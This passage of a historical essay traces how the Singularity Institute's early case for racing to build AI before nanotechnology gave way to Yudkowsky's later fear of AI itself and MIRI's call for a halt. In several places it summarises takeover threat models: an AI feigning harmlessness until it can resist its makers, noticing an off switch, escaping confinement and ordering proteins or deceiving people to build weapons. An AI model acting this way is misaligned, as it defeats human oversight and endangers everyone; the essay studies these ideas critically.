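Yudkowsky kept using the argument after the founding. In October 2000 Leitl suggested that killing a few AI researchers by mistake would be better than letting them destroy everyone. Yudkowsky replied on a mailing list that if Leitl was wrong, the result would be "a planet full of people who were wiped out by grey goo." He added that by Leitl's reasoning he would have the right to kill Leitl for slowing down AI in favour of nanotechnology. He signed the message as the Institute's research fellow but did not present this as the Institute's position. He had said the year before that grey goo did not worry him, so he may have been using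 it as shorthand for any nanotechnology disaster.

Later that month Yudkowsky gave a reason for haste that did not depend on nanotechnology. He calculated that if a $1 million organisation brought the Singularity four days closer, it would save six lives for every ten dollars. That comes to 600,000 lives, or 150,000 a day, which is roughly how many people die each day from all causes. A subscriber named Samantha Atkins objected that reaching the Singularity might destroy billions of lives, and that the work had to be broader than a race. Brian Atkins, who quoted Yudkowsky's calculation in his reply, answered that Yudkowsky meant a friendly Singularity, but he did not say how racing would affect the chance of reaching one.

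Brian Atkins made a more general case for going ahead. In June 2000, a month before the founding, he wrote that nobody could know whether the first AI would kill everyone, and that people should ask how far they could reduce that risk and how it compared with the risks of not building the AI. In another message, *Spock's dilemma Re*, Atkins (2000) used a scene from a *Star Trek* film in which Spock has to guess at a calculation or let everyone die. He concluded that an educated guess was the only rational choice "compared to the alternatives". His argument has the same structure as Yudkowsky's, and he may well have had nanotechnology in mind, but he did not name it in either message.

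In November Spike Jones pointed out that Drexler and Merkle described safeguards whenever they spoke about nanotechnology, and asked what the Institute's equivalent was. Atkins replied that its work on safety was still conceptual and that its plans did not currently include an off switch. The Institute meant to reduce every risk it could before turning the AI on. He thought it was better placed to do this than the Foresight Institute was with nanotechnology, because it would control the AI's starting conditions and could run simulations. The competitor he mentioned was another AI project, due by 2003 at the latest, which he thought had some chance of "waking up". He wished AI had its own Foresight Institute.

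## What did the founders owe to the Foresight Institute?

Atkins wished AI had its own version of the Foresight Institute, an educational nonprofit in Palo Alto, California. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the institute in 1986 to prepare people for the technology described in *Engines of Creation*. It published a newsletter, awarded a prize named after the physicist Richard Feynman, and ran a series of conferences on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud presented his paper on war at one of these conferences.

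The Foresight Institute's press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) explains why Drexler started so early. He expected the public to eventually notice nanotechnology, and thought humanity's chances would be better if "a sound set of ideas" was already spreading by then.

Foresight called its regular supporters Senior Associates and invited them to weekend meetings known as Gatherings. The organisers told people not to bother with suits and ties and suggested they bring a business plan, a book draft or a swimsuit.

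### The links, 2000–2004

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropians list, and no known record shows Foresight paying for the Singularity Institute or taking part in its founding. Foresight mainly gave the founders an audience, some of it from the same circle as the list. For example, Tom W. Bell, the law professor who hosted the September 2000 Gathering, had co-founded the magazine *Extropy* with Max More.

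By March 2000 Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, and he signed his request for nanocomputers with that title. The title did not make him a member of staff. The institute also described Ray Kurzweil and John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation as Senior Associates on its website.

The next Gathering, on 19–21 May, was subtitled "Confronting Singularity". The invitation, the Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), lists nanoweapons, uploading and AI among the topics for about 200 people to discuss in small groups. The organisers expected these technologies to arrive in one to three decades. They disagreed with the view that projections beyond a Singularity were useless, and hoped to affect the outcome "by influencing initial conditions".

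Yudkowsky hurried to finish a new version of his seed AI design, "Coding a Transhuman AI", before this meeting. Timelines dates version 2.0a to 18 May, the day before the Gathering opened, and quotes a note saying he had "rushed" it out in time. This deadline was probably Foresight's largest direct effect on the Institute's plans. When Yudkowsky abandoned the idea of an AI industry that September, he said the main reason was the improved understanding of seed AI in this version.

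The Singularity Institute was six weeks old when Yudkowsky was due to present it at the next Gathering. The Foresight Institute's programme, *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000), lists his twenty-minute talk on the afternoon of Sunday 10 September, followed by ten minutes of questions. The organisers wrote that he had a plan to make machine intelligence happen sooner, "because in his view we need it right now."

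Several people who mattered to Yudkowsky's plans were on the same programme. Drexler was scheduled to speak on the Saturday, and so was Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, from which Yudkowsky hoped to get nanocomputers. Peter Thiel, who became an important donor to the Institute five years later, was scheduled to talk about PayPal two hours before Yudkowsky's slot. The organisers warned that the programme could change at any time, and it does not show who talked to whom.

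In April 2001 the Foresight Institute's news site, Nanodot, carried two announcements by Yudkowsky. In one, he reported the Singularity Institute's tax-exempt status and reminded readers about a Singularity interest group at that weekend's Gathering. In the other, *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, he invited people to discuss his draft on Friendly AI there. Because he wrote both, they show that Foresight was willing to publicise his work but not that it agreed with him.

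Drexler did praise the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), released that June. In a comment printed at the front, Drexler credited the Singularity Institute with beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". Yudkowsky had hoped for his endorsement since writing the Plan. But Drexler was praising work on making AI safe, and he did not mention a race against nanotechnology.

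The evidence for the last two links is weaker, because both come from the reposted Wikipedia article *Yudkowsky*, which gives the wrong date for the Institute's founding. According to the article, Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Foundations of Order" at a 2003 Gathering, presenting seed AI as a new source of order, distinct from evolution. The article also reports that in October 2004 the Institute announced an advisory board with two initial members, Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson, then a vice president of Foresight. Even if both reports are right, they concern the Institute's later connections, not its founding.

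### The Foresight Guidelines

Yudkowsky and Foresight shared a fear of nanotechnology but disagreed about what to do. Foresight wanted people to develop it safely, and in February 1999 it brought twelve people, including Drexler, Peterson and Merkle, to Monterey, California, to draft rules. Freitas reviewed the draft. Foresight invited Bill Joy to a discussion of it in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Foresight published the first public version of the rules on 14 June 2000, six weeks before Yudkowsky and his co-founders incorporated the Singularity Institute.

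The most important rule in the Foresight Institute's published Guidelines was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in "a natural, uncontrolled environment." Designers could make a machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it could not keep running if it escaped. They could also make it operate only on broadcast instructions, or set a date on which it would stop working.

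Another rule was meant to stop replicators from evolving. When a bacterium makes a small mistake in copying its genes, the copy often still works, and natural selection can favour it. Foresight wanted replicators to carry encrypted blueprints, so that any copying error would scramble the instructions rather than produce a slightly different working machine.

Other rules applied to developers, who were to keep records that would allow others to trace every replicating system, and to share the means of making such systems only with people who accepted the Guidelines. Companies that complied might get cheaper insurance, while those that refused would, if possible, lose access to patents and markets. Foresight modeled the Guidelines on the rules for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health had issued almost 25 years earlier. Privately funded laboratories had continued to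 submit their experiments for review under those rules even though they did not have to.

### Openness or a race

Foresight had a different race in mind. Merkle argued in the press release that democratic countries should develop nanotechnology under public oversight, partly to "pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes." He wanted responsible people to get nanotechnology first, while Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to exist before anyone got it.

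Foresight and Yudkowsky also both distrusted bans. Foresight's drafting group wrote that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. Yudkowsky had a similar rule that somebody in any large group will do the thing you fear. But the people who would evade a ban could also ignore a voluntary code. Foresight answered that responsible developers would be ahead of them and could build defences. Yudkowsky thought those defences, Drexler's active shields, would lose to weapons.

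Like Foresight's proposal for sealed laboratories, the Guidelines offered little protection against a government, which could leave out the vitamins and expiry dates. The drafting group recognised that countries needed some way to restrict military misuse, but it did not endorse any treaty.

Foresight's openness also conflicted with Yudkowsky's worry about naively published research, though his own Plan would have made an AI's code public.

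Much of the disagreement was about timing. In June 2000 Foresight wrote that the full development of nanotechnology was "still decades away", which left time to discuss the rules and eventually turn them into enforceable law. Yudkowsky thought there was an even chance that the technology would arrive by 2010. If it was decades away, a voluntary code was a sensible first step and rushing to build an untested superintelligence was hard to justify, but if it arrived by 2010, the code might still be in draft when the first weapons appeared.

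Foresight later paid more attention to weapons. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that the main risk from molecular factories was what people would make in them, including large quantities of cheap conventional weapons. That was close to Gubrud's concern in 1997. But Jacobstein still proposed combining regulation, monitoring and an artificial "immune system" that defenders would deploy in advance. He admitted that an attacker might turn such a system against itself, and wanted several layers of security to prevent this.

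The two sides also differed on whether one system should have so much power. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected a benevolent superintelligence to become the single "Sysop" of the Solar System. The alternative was many AIs that each controlled their own territory, which he compared to turning over cards from a deck. If new AIs kept appearing, one would eventually be an aggressor and consume everyone whom an existing superintelligence did not protect. His argument assumes that the earlier AIs would not join forces to stop the aggressor.

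Foresight's leaders preferred to divide power, whereas the Sysop would have had only its own goals to restrain it. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a later Foresight paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, proposed various decentralised ways to reduce existential risks rather than one overall strategy. It opened with James Madison's argument that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also be made to control itself.

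### The Institute's own guidelines

On 14 June 2001, a year to the day after Foresight's announcement, the Singularity Institute published its "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI". The matching date may be a coincidence. The Wikipedia article calls the document analogous to Foresight's, and the two are clearly similar in that each is a list of design rules that a small nonprofit addressed to other developers long before anyone could build the machines it covered. *Creating Friendly AI* supplied the theory behind the Institute's list.

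The rules themselves were very different. Several of the Institute's recommendations, as Hibbard described them, dealt with how an AI should learn and revise its "supergoal", the goal that all its other goals serve. The fifth required the AI to model the process that had created it, because programmers might write down a goal that did not express what they meant. An AI that understood how the mistake had happened could work out what they intended and follow that instead.

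The table compares the Foresight Guidelines with the Institute's approach, using both Hibbard's description and *Creating Friendly AI*.

| Question | Foresight, 2000 | Singularity Institute, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the machine safe? | Artificial fuel, broadcast instructions and expiry dates | Benevolent goals, on the assumption that nobody can restrain it by force |
| What happens if its instructions contain an error? | The blueprint becomes unreadable and copying stops | The AI recognises the error and corrects it |
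| Should it change over time? | No | Yes, by redesigning itself |
| Should developers use evolution? | Foresight discourages it | Yudkowsky expects it to make Friendliness harder to achieve |
| Who decides whether a design is acceptable? | Developers at first, perhaps with inspectors and legal penalties later | Mainly the programmers |

The Singularity Institute could not have adopted most of Foresight's rules. Forbidding a seed AI to change would defeat the AI's purpose, and a superintelligence might find a way to make its own "vitamin". Yudkowsky rejected any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought it would work for a while and then fail completely. His view of evolution had also changed since March 2000, when he asked for a computer large enough to evolve a population of minds.

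Foresight's rules were easier to check. An inspector could put a replicator in a sealed chamber without its artificial fuel and see whether it made copies. Hibbard complained that the Singularity Institute had set no rigorous standards for words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a rich company or a government could define them to suit itself. The Institute asked him in response to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did.

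### Which ideas did the Institute inherit?

The idea the founders are most likely to have taken from Foresight is designing safeguards before a technology exists. Drexler had argued for this since 1986, and Yudkowsky, who knew Foresight's work well, recommended that AI projects build in features from the start that they might need later. But Foresight had itself borrowed from the genetic engineers, and Isaac Asimov had invented laws for fictional robots in the 1940s. Yudkowsky could have had the idea without Foresight, though Foresight gave him a working example of an organisation built around it.

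Foresight also showed that a few people outside government could try to shape a technology by starting early. The organisers of the May 2000 Gathering wanted to create and spread "memes", or infectious ideas, and the Plan has a section called "Spreading the right memes". The word was common among transhumanists, so this is weak evidence that the Plan borrowed from Foresight. Foresight hoped for an informed public, whereas Yudkowsky thought the safest path to the Singularity would involve "no fad television programs" about it, though he doubted that it could escape public attention.

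Drexler's active shields seem to have influenced the Sysop. Yudkowsky imagined the Sysop sweeping the Earth with molecular machines and then keeping an unobtrusive presence everywhere to prevent attacks. The result would be much like a planet-wide shield, except that a superintelligence would design and run it before anyone had weapons to use against it.

The debt is harder to establish for self-replication. *Creating Friendly AI* credits *Engines of Creation* with raising the problem that beings able to copy themselves very quickly could use up everything available. Yudkowsky proposed dividing the Solar System among the people alive at the Singularity and requiring anyone who created a new person to give that person enough to live on. This proposal responded directly to Drexler, but it concerned life after the Singularity. The idea of a program that repeatedly improves itself owed more to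 Vinge and to Lenat's Eurisko.

Foresight later decided that nanotechnology did not need self-copying machines. It wrote in the 2004 version of its Guidelines that specialised molecular tools fixed in a factory would be simpler, more efficient and safer, and that each tool would be as inert outside the factory as a light bulb out of its socket. The Singularity Institute could not make seed AI safer in an equivalent way, because its whole plan depended on a machine that could improve itself.

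## How did AI replace nanotechnology as the Institute's main fear?

In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and that AI was the best way to prevent this. By the end of 2004 he thought that AI itself was the danger. His views had changed in three ways, at different times. He came to rank AI as a greater danger than nanotechnology. He also stopped believing that hurrying to build AI made humanity safer. And he came to see nanotechnology mainly as a tool that a hostile AI might use, rather than as a technology that AI had to be built before.

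The table gives his position, or the Institute's, at five dates.

| Date | Greater danger | Would hurrying to build AI help? | Part played by nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Nanotechnology | Yes | AI's rival, and a tool for a benevolent AI |
| June 2001 | Nanotechnology | Yes, with some extra work on safety | AI's rival, and a tool for any advanced AI |
| December 2004 | AI | Only if the AI is Friendly | No longer the opponent in the race |
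| 2010 | AI | No, because a race rewards carelessness | Absent from the Institute's summary of the danger |
| 2025 | AI | No, and everyone should stop | One of several tools a hostile AI might use |

### Nanotechnology in *Creating Friendly AI*

In January 2001 Yudkowsky still told the Extropians that AI was "much less risky than nanotechnology". He thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, but he couldn't imagine a way to develop nanotechnology that didn't end in a short war.

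That June, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky again called AI safer than nanotechnology, but said that which to pursue first should depend instead on how much success with one would help with the other. A Friendly AI could design defences against nanotechnology and refuse to design weapons, while safe assemblers would do much less to make a later AI safe. He concluded that Friendly AI was "the best challenge to confront first." This argument could hold even if AI were the more dangerous technology, as long as somebody knew how to make it Friendly.

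Yudkowsky was already more worried about AI than that ranking suggests. He wrote that a hostile superhuman AI would probably mean a total loss for humanity even if its makers locked it in a basement with no Internet connection and only a text terminal. He thought Douglas Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by switching on Eurisko, because nobody had ever run a program of that kind. Manhattan Project scientists had at least calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. It disturbed Yudkowsky that, as far as he knew, nobody had even asked whether Eurisko might run away.

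Seven months after Brian Atkins said that the Institute's plans did not include an off switch, Yudkowsky also proposed one. He wanted every self-improving program to count its own improvements and stop if it made too many before a programmer checked them. In his example, a program that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself at 50,000 unchecked changes. At 51,000 it would save its work and shut down. He admitted that this would not catch an AI that became dangerous within the first 50,000 changes. A more advanced AI would notice the switch, so its programmers would have to give it a reason to cooperate.

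### The price of waiting

The nanotechnology deadline still mattered in deciding whether an AI was safe enough to run. Yudkowsky's test was to weigh the safety its programmers could gain by waiting against the risk of "planetary Armageddon" in the meantime. He listed military nanotechnology, biological warfare and someone else's hostile AI among the possible causes.

Some invented figures show how the deadline could change the decision. Suppose another year's work would cut the chance that the AI was hostile from 12% to 10%. If the chance of some other fatal disaster that year was 5%, humanity's chance of survival would be 88% if the programmers ran the AI at once and 85.5% if they waited. If the chance of disaster was only 1%, waiting would raise the chance of survival from 88% to 89.1%. Programmers who thought nanowar was close would therefore run an AI that other programmers would keep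 working on.

Yudkowsky also had a reason to hurry that didn't depend on nanotechnology. Faster computers would make it easier to build an AI, because researchers could make up for a lack of insight with brute force, but he saw no reason to think they would make it easier to give the AI good goals. In 2001 he thought that building an AI on existing computers would take more genius than making it Friendly, so anyone who could build one could probably also make it Friendly. But if chips doubled in power every two years, they would be 32 times as powerful after a decade, and less capable people might be able to build an AI. He thought that with enough computing power, somebody might create one by accident.

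This is a good argument for starting safety research early, but a weaker one for building AI early. Yudkowsky's comparison accounted for the faster computers that researchers would have if they waited, but not for the extra time they would have to think.

He could recommend both speed and safety because he expected safety to take little extra work. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would put no more than a tenth as many programmer-hours into Friendliness as into the rest of the AI. If the AI took ten years to build, the extra work would add at most one year for the same team. A careless rival would gain little by skipping it, and better funding or cleverer researchers would usually matter more.

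His own experience should have made him doubt that estimate. In September 2000 he had paused work on his AI design to write what he expected to be a small section about Friendliness. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first draft eight months later in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* It was 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the design. A long explanation can lead to a short program, but the problem had turned out much bigger than he expected.

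### Late 2002

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical essays in September 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled asking himself how he had failed to notice that nanotechnology might cause human extinction. He decided that he had been too attached to its benefits. But he wrote that it took "a stronger boot to the head" before he checked whether he had made the same mistake about AI.

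He had worried less about AI because he believed a superintelligence would be moral. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Read the Sequences), another of the essays, describes how he argued for this in 1997. If some goals were objectively right, he reasoned, a mind far cleverer than ours would discover and adopt them. If no goals were right, nothing of real value could be lost. Either way, he thought, the programmers did not have to work out what the AI should value, so they could concentrate on finishing it.

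Both halves of this argument have a gap. An AI could learn exactly what people mean by "right" without having the goal of doing it, just as a person can learn the rules of chess without wanting to play. And people can value their lives whether or not objective morality exists. Timelines dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence might not follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003.

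Yudkowsky himself dated the decisive moment to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would really have done, saw that they would have killed him, and knew he had to stop. He had come to think that only a very small fraction of possible AIs were ones people would want, and that programmers who did not know how to aim for one would almost certainly build something else.

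The nanotechnology deadline had helped to put off this moment, because it gave him something worse to compare AI with. If the alternative was nanowar, an AI project with a large chance of killing everyone could still be the best one available. He wrote that in 2002 he understood that he "was not being graded on a curve", and that even the best project could be fatal. He also recalled that when he began to take the safety problem seriously in 2001, he repeated his old arguments against giving up technologies instead of asking whether AI should slow down. *Creating Friendly AI* supports this recollection. One of his objections there to people who wanted to give up AI was that they might "slow down AI relative to nanotechnology".

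The essays are recollections that Yudkowsky wrote partly to teach rationality, so he had a reason to draw clear lessons from events. The older messages support his memory that he became afraid of nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. He was arguing about nuclear attacks on active shields in August 1997.

They fit less well with his claim that he once thought the coming of superintelligence was "invulnerable". In 1999 and 2000 he had written several times that AIs might wipe people out. His explanation was that he had acknowledged the danger without feeling it was real. His earlier beliefs suggest another explanation. In 1999 his ultimate aim was to serve whatever goals were objectively right, so he might not have seen human extinction as a failure if an AI had a good enough reason for it.

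Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to write the AI, but he still meant to build one. In 2004 the Institute was still looking for programmers and published a job description for them. The Institute as a whole was slower to change. According to Timelines, the Institute made the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research in 2007, and a year later it gave a grant to found OpenCog, his open-source attempt at general AI. Goertzel left the post in 2010, after the Institute had played down the project.

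Goertzel also continued to make a version of the founders' argument. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* describes his proposal for an "AGI Nanny", a machine that would look after humanity while people developed nanotechnology and other dangerous inventions.

### A different opponent

Yudkowsky still thought in terms of a race after 2002, but now against progress in computing. On 9 December that year he wrote that he would like organisations to try to enhance human intelligence, and he offered them his ideas if somebody would spend at least $100 million a year. He thought such work was getting too little attention to attract that support, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking." Moore's Law is the trend for computer chips to become about twice as powerful every two years. A reader who quoted the message in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* could not tell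 whether Yudkowsky had written it before or after his change of mind, but in either case the deadline that worried him in that passage came from computers.

Two years later, Yudkowsky described the new race on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He wrote that somebody had to build a Friendly AI before "someone hacks together a self-improving thing that goes FOOM". "Foom" was slang for an AI's sudden leap in intelligence. He thought the careless AI would be hard to build, but easier than the Friendly one.

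This was very different from his estimate that safety would add a tenth to the work. If a careful team needs eleven years and a careless one needs ten, slightly better researchers can make up the difference. If safety doubles the work, the careful team needs twenty years, and a general speed-up in AI research will not let it catch up. At twice the speed, the careful team would finish in ten years and the careless team in five.

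By November 2005, the reposted Wikipedia article *Yudkowsky* described the Institute's main donors as people who thought rogue AI was a greater threat than weapons of mass destruction, including nanotechnological weapons. The article gives no survey or other evidence, so it is a poor guide to what each donor believed, but it shows how somebody who followed the Institute closely described its supporters. It also puts developing a theory of Friendly AI before writing the software, which matches what Yudkowsky remembered deciding in 2002.

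The Institute's 2010 summary of the danger left out nanotechnology. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that an AI would not have to hate people to kill them, because almost any goal takes energy and materials, and people need the same resources to live. Such an AI might also pretend to be harmless until it was strong enough to resist its makers. The paper's list of what a safe AI could do for humanity included averting nuclear risks but not preventing nanowar.

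### When haste lowers the odds

Yudkowsky could change his mind about rushing to build AI without becoming more hopeful about nanotechnology. Rushing helps only if humanity is more likely to survive an early AI than nanotechnology, and he had come to think early AIs were more dangerous than he had believed.

If humanity had a 5% chance of surviving nanotechnology, a crash programme that raised the chance of AI arriving first from 20% to 60% would be worthwhile, provided the AI had a 30% chance of being benevolent. If the AI had only a 1% chance of being benevolent, the programme would cut humanity's chance of survival from 4.2% to 2.6%.

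Going slowly enough to raise that 1% to 30% would be better, even if the delay cut AI's chance of winning back to 20% and nanotechnology meant certain death. Humanity's chance of survival would then be 6%, compared with 0.6% for the hurried project. But this works only if researchers can use the extra time to solve the safety problem.

Yudkowsky put the point differently in the 2008 essay, writing that however good your argument for taking a risk, Nature is "still allowed to say 'So what?' and kill you." That is equally true of waiting, so it does not settle whether to race. The case against racing rests on his claim that an AI will almost certainly be hostile unless its makers have solved the problem first.

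Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, challenged this in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky's group would probably finish too late to matter. Legg preferred to make the first such machine as safe as possible. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence, he wanted it to be one that would "only probably kill us" rather than one that almost certainly would.

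Vladimir Nesov replied that there was no point in getting there faster unless you knew your plan led to a good outcome. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that researchers had to stop thinking about their rivals and "the ticking clock" to see what the problem required.

Legg thought partial safety was worth pursuing, and Nesov disagreed. Suppose a carelessly built AI would leave humanity a 1% chance of survival. If a team that insists on a full solution has a 10% chance of finishing first, and its AI would leave a 40% chance, humanity's overall chance is 4.9%. A team that settles for partial safety has a 50% chance of finishing first. Legg is right if that team's AI would leave a 10% chance, because the overall chance rises to 5.5%. If partial safety is no better than carelessness, the overall chance is only 1%, and Nesov is right.

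By 2010 the Institute treated an AI arms race as a danger in itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted research into international cooperation to avoid one, because the winner might be whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed.

### A tool for the AI

Nanotechnology remained part of Yudkowsky's thinking. He had always expected a superintelligence to master it, and a hostile AI could take over a laboratory like Zyvex's as easily as a benevolent AI could.

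In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky advised programmers to assume that their AI would have its own nanotechnology. He thought this likely, but the assumption also added a margin of safety, as when engineers design a bridge for heavier traffic than they expect. An AI that stayed Friendly with that much power could probably be trusted to run a city's traffic lights, but an AI might do that job well and still not be safe with nanotechnology.

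Yudkowsky still thought the AI could build nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins from commercial laboratories. The missing knowledge was how a protein's chain folds into the shape that determines its function. An AI that understood folding well enough could design proteins that work as machine parts, and he expected the process to take about as long as the laboratories needed to fill the orders.

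This was too optimistic about folding, at least as he stated it. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, but assemblers did not follow. Designing many proteins that join up into a working factory is much harder than predicting the shape of one. A superintelligence might manage it, but it would need more than the ability to predict folding.

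The new danger was in one way closer to grey goo than to nanowar. Yudkowsky discussed the example of an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the Solar System into computers to work on it. Nobody in this example wants a weapon, and the machines consume everything by accident. In 1999 he had dismissed accidents of this kind because he thought any half-sane designer could prevent them. He now thought that sane designers could still give an AI the wrong goal.

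Some people who took AI risk seriously wished he would leave nanotechnology out of the argument. In *For FAI*, an online discussion of whether nanotechnology helped the case for Friendly AI, one participant compared building molecular machines to making any Lego structure you liked by shaking the bin while blindfolded. The participant thought superhuman AI was more likely than self-copying nanomachines, and pointed out that a story requiring both must be less likely than one requiring AI alone. If there were a 50% chance of superintelligence, and a 40% chance that it could then build such machines, the chance of both would be 20%.

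The objection counts against any forecast that depends on nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky had said in 2001 that an AI probably would not need it. A superintelligence might use engineered diseases, hacked computers or people it had deceived. Nanotechnology would mainly affect how fast the disaster happened and whether anyone could recover. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and make its chips would have a reason to keep some of them alive, at least until robots could do the work. An AI with self-copying factories could do without people much sooner.

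Yudkowsky used the example again in his 2008 book chapter and in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay about why he expected AI to kill everyone. In the essay, an AI orders proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them, which produces artificial bacteria that live on sunlight and elements from the air. These closely resemble the airborne replicators that Freitas analysed in 2000 and that Hal Finney doubted anyone could build, but Yudkowsky expected their designer to be far more capable than any human engineer.

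In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe one possible course of events in which an escaped AI does great harm with an engineered disease before it has advanced molecular machines. They mainly argue that people do not know how to give a superintelligence the goals they want it to have, and that it would find some way to win.

### From a race to a halt

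For many years after he gave up racing, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make others stop. In 2001 he had written that he would like to see the world give up nuclear weapons, as a test, before he believed in a worldwide retreat from computing. The Institute's 2010 paper argued that a restrictive treaty on AI would be difficult to enforce because AI offered such large benefits and competitive advantages. In the 2016 Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he still doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for very long.

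The Institute's founding argument began from the claim that nobody could hold back AI or nanotechnology for long. But in March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on the largest AI training runs, and MIRI now wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence.

One reason to think they could is that today's most capable AIs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips and watch the buildings that house them. Eugene Leitl had made much the same point about hardware to Brian Atkins in 2000.

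Yudkowsky's 2001 objections still apply to this plan. He predicted that a ban would give the advantage to countries and groups that ignored it, and that better computers would eventually let one person build AI in a basement. A halt would therefore have to include nearly every country capable of building the machines and keep up with improvements in chips and software.

The biggest change was in Yudkowsky's view of what a careful country would lose by holding back. In 2001 he thought that a responsible group could build a Friendly AI and use it to protect everyone, so a ban that stopped only responsible groups would lose humanity its best chance. He and Soares now argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a country loses nothing worth having by staying out of the race, but it still needs the others to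 stop.

A halt would also need to lead to a solution. Yudkowsky suggests using the time to make some people more intelligent, in the hope that they could solve the problem that today's researchers cannot. This is a return to an idea for which he wanted $100 million a year in December 2002.

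## Which should come first if both technologies are dangerous?

Yudkowsky gave up racing to build AI, but he kept part of the founding argument. In 2008 he still wanted a superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, provided it was Friendly. Nick Bostrom, who in 1997 had called faith in active shields blind, argued for the same order in 2002 and 2014. By 2014, though, he was much less sure that putting AI first meant building it quickly.

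### Bostrom's case for superintelligence first

Bostrom presented an early version of his argument at Foresight's Gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Brian Atkins, Gubrud and Freitas for their comments. The finished paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), covers risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It ranks the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly by probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. By 2006 Bostrom had moved superintelligence up to second in another rough ranking, but nanotechnological weapons were still first, according to IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007).

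Bostrom doubted that governments could completely ban any technology with large commercial value. An imperfect ban would be good enough for many technologies, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology was a machine that copied itself in the wild. He thought people had more control over how fast each technology developed, and perhaps over which came first. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, for example, it would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

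Superintelligence was hard to classify because it was both a danger and a possible protection. Bostrom argued for developing it early, since people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and it could reduce the danger from nanotechnology. He expected destructive replicators to be much easier to build than a defence against them, which would leave the world exposed until the defence was ready. A superintelligence could shorten that period by designing the defence faster.

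Some invented figures show how much the time needed to build a defence could matter. If attackers had a 2% chance of destroying the world in each year without a defence, and human engineers needed ten years to build one, the total risk would be about 18%. If a superintelligence needed six months, the risk would be about 1%.

Nanotechnology would do little to make a later superintelligence safe. If nanotechnology came first, Bostrom thought, governments might have to restrict every assembler in the world until defences were ready. They would press reluctant countries to accept monitoring and, as a last resort, attack any that refused. Gubrud had feared that nanotechnology would give countries reasons to strike first, and this policy would give them another.

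The argument for developing superintelligence first depends largely on Bostrom's claim that people would have to face it eventually. If they could do without it forever, developing it first would add a risk they might have avoided. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he stated the claim more carefully, conjecturing that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

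### How each technology would affect the other

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people should ask how far they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology, and which order they would prefer within those limits. He thought speeding up a technology was usually easier, because a small group might raise $100 million for research, but slowing down a dangerous one would take a political movement.

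As in 2001, Yudkowsky put Friendly AI first because he could not see how nanotechnology would help anyone build it. He also still doubted that shields would come before weapons. People had guns for centuries before bullet-proof vests, and they used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine.

In the chapter he also applied his old worry about faster computers to nanotechnology. He wrote that it would be a "negative interaction" if huge nanocomputers made AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly. Two paragraphs later he dropped the condition and counted any increase in computing power as "a net negative".

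Yudkowsky was blunter in a blog post, *Total Nano Domination* (2008). He expected somebody to "brute-force an unFriendly AI" on a nanocomputer and the world to end soon afterwards. In March 2000 he had wanted nanocomputers as soon as possible so that he and three other researchers could try something similar.

One reader doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would be enough, but Yudkowsky's concern does not depend on pure brute force. AI companies now train their models with enormous amounts of computing power and only partly understand how the models work. They got this far without nanocomputers, but their success supports his view that computing power can make up for a lack of understanding.

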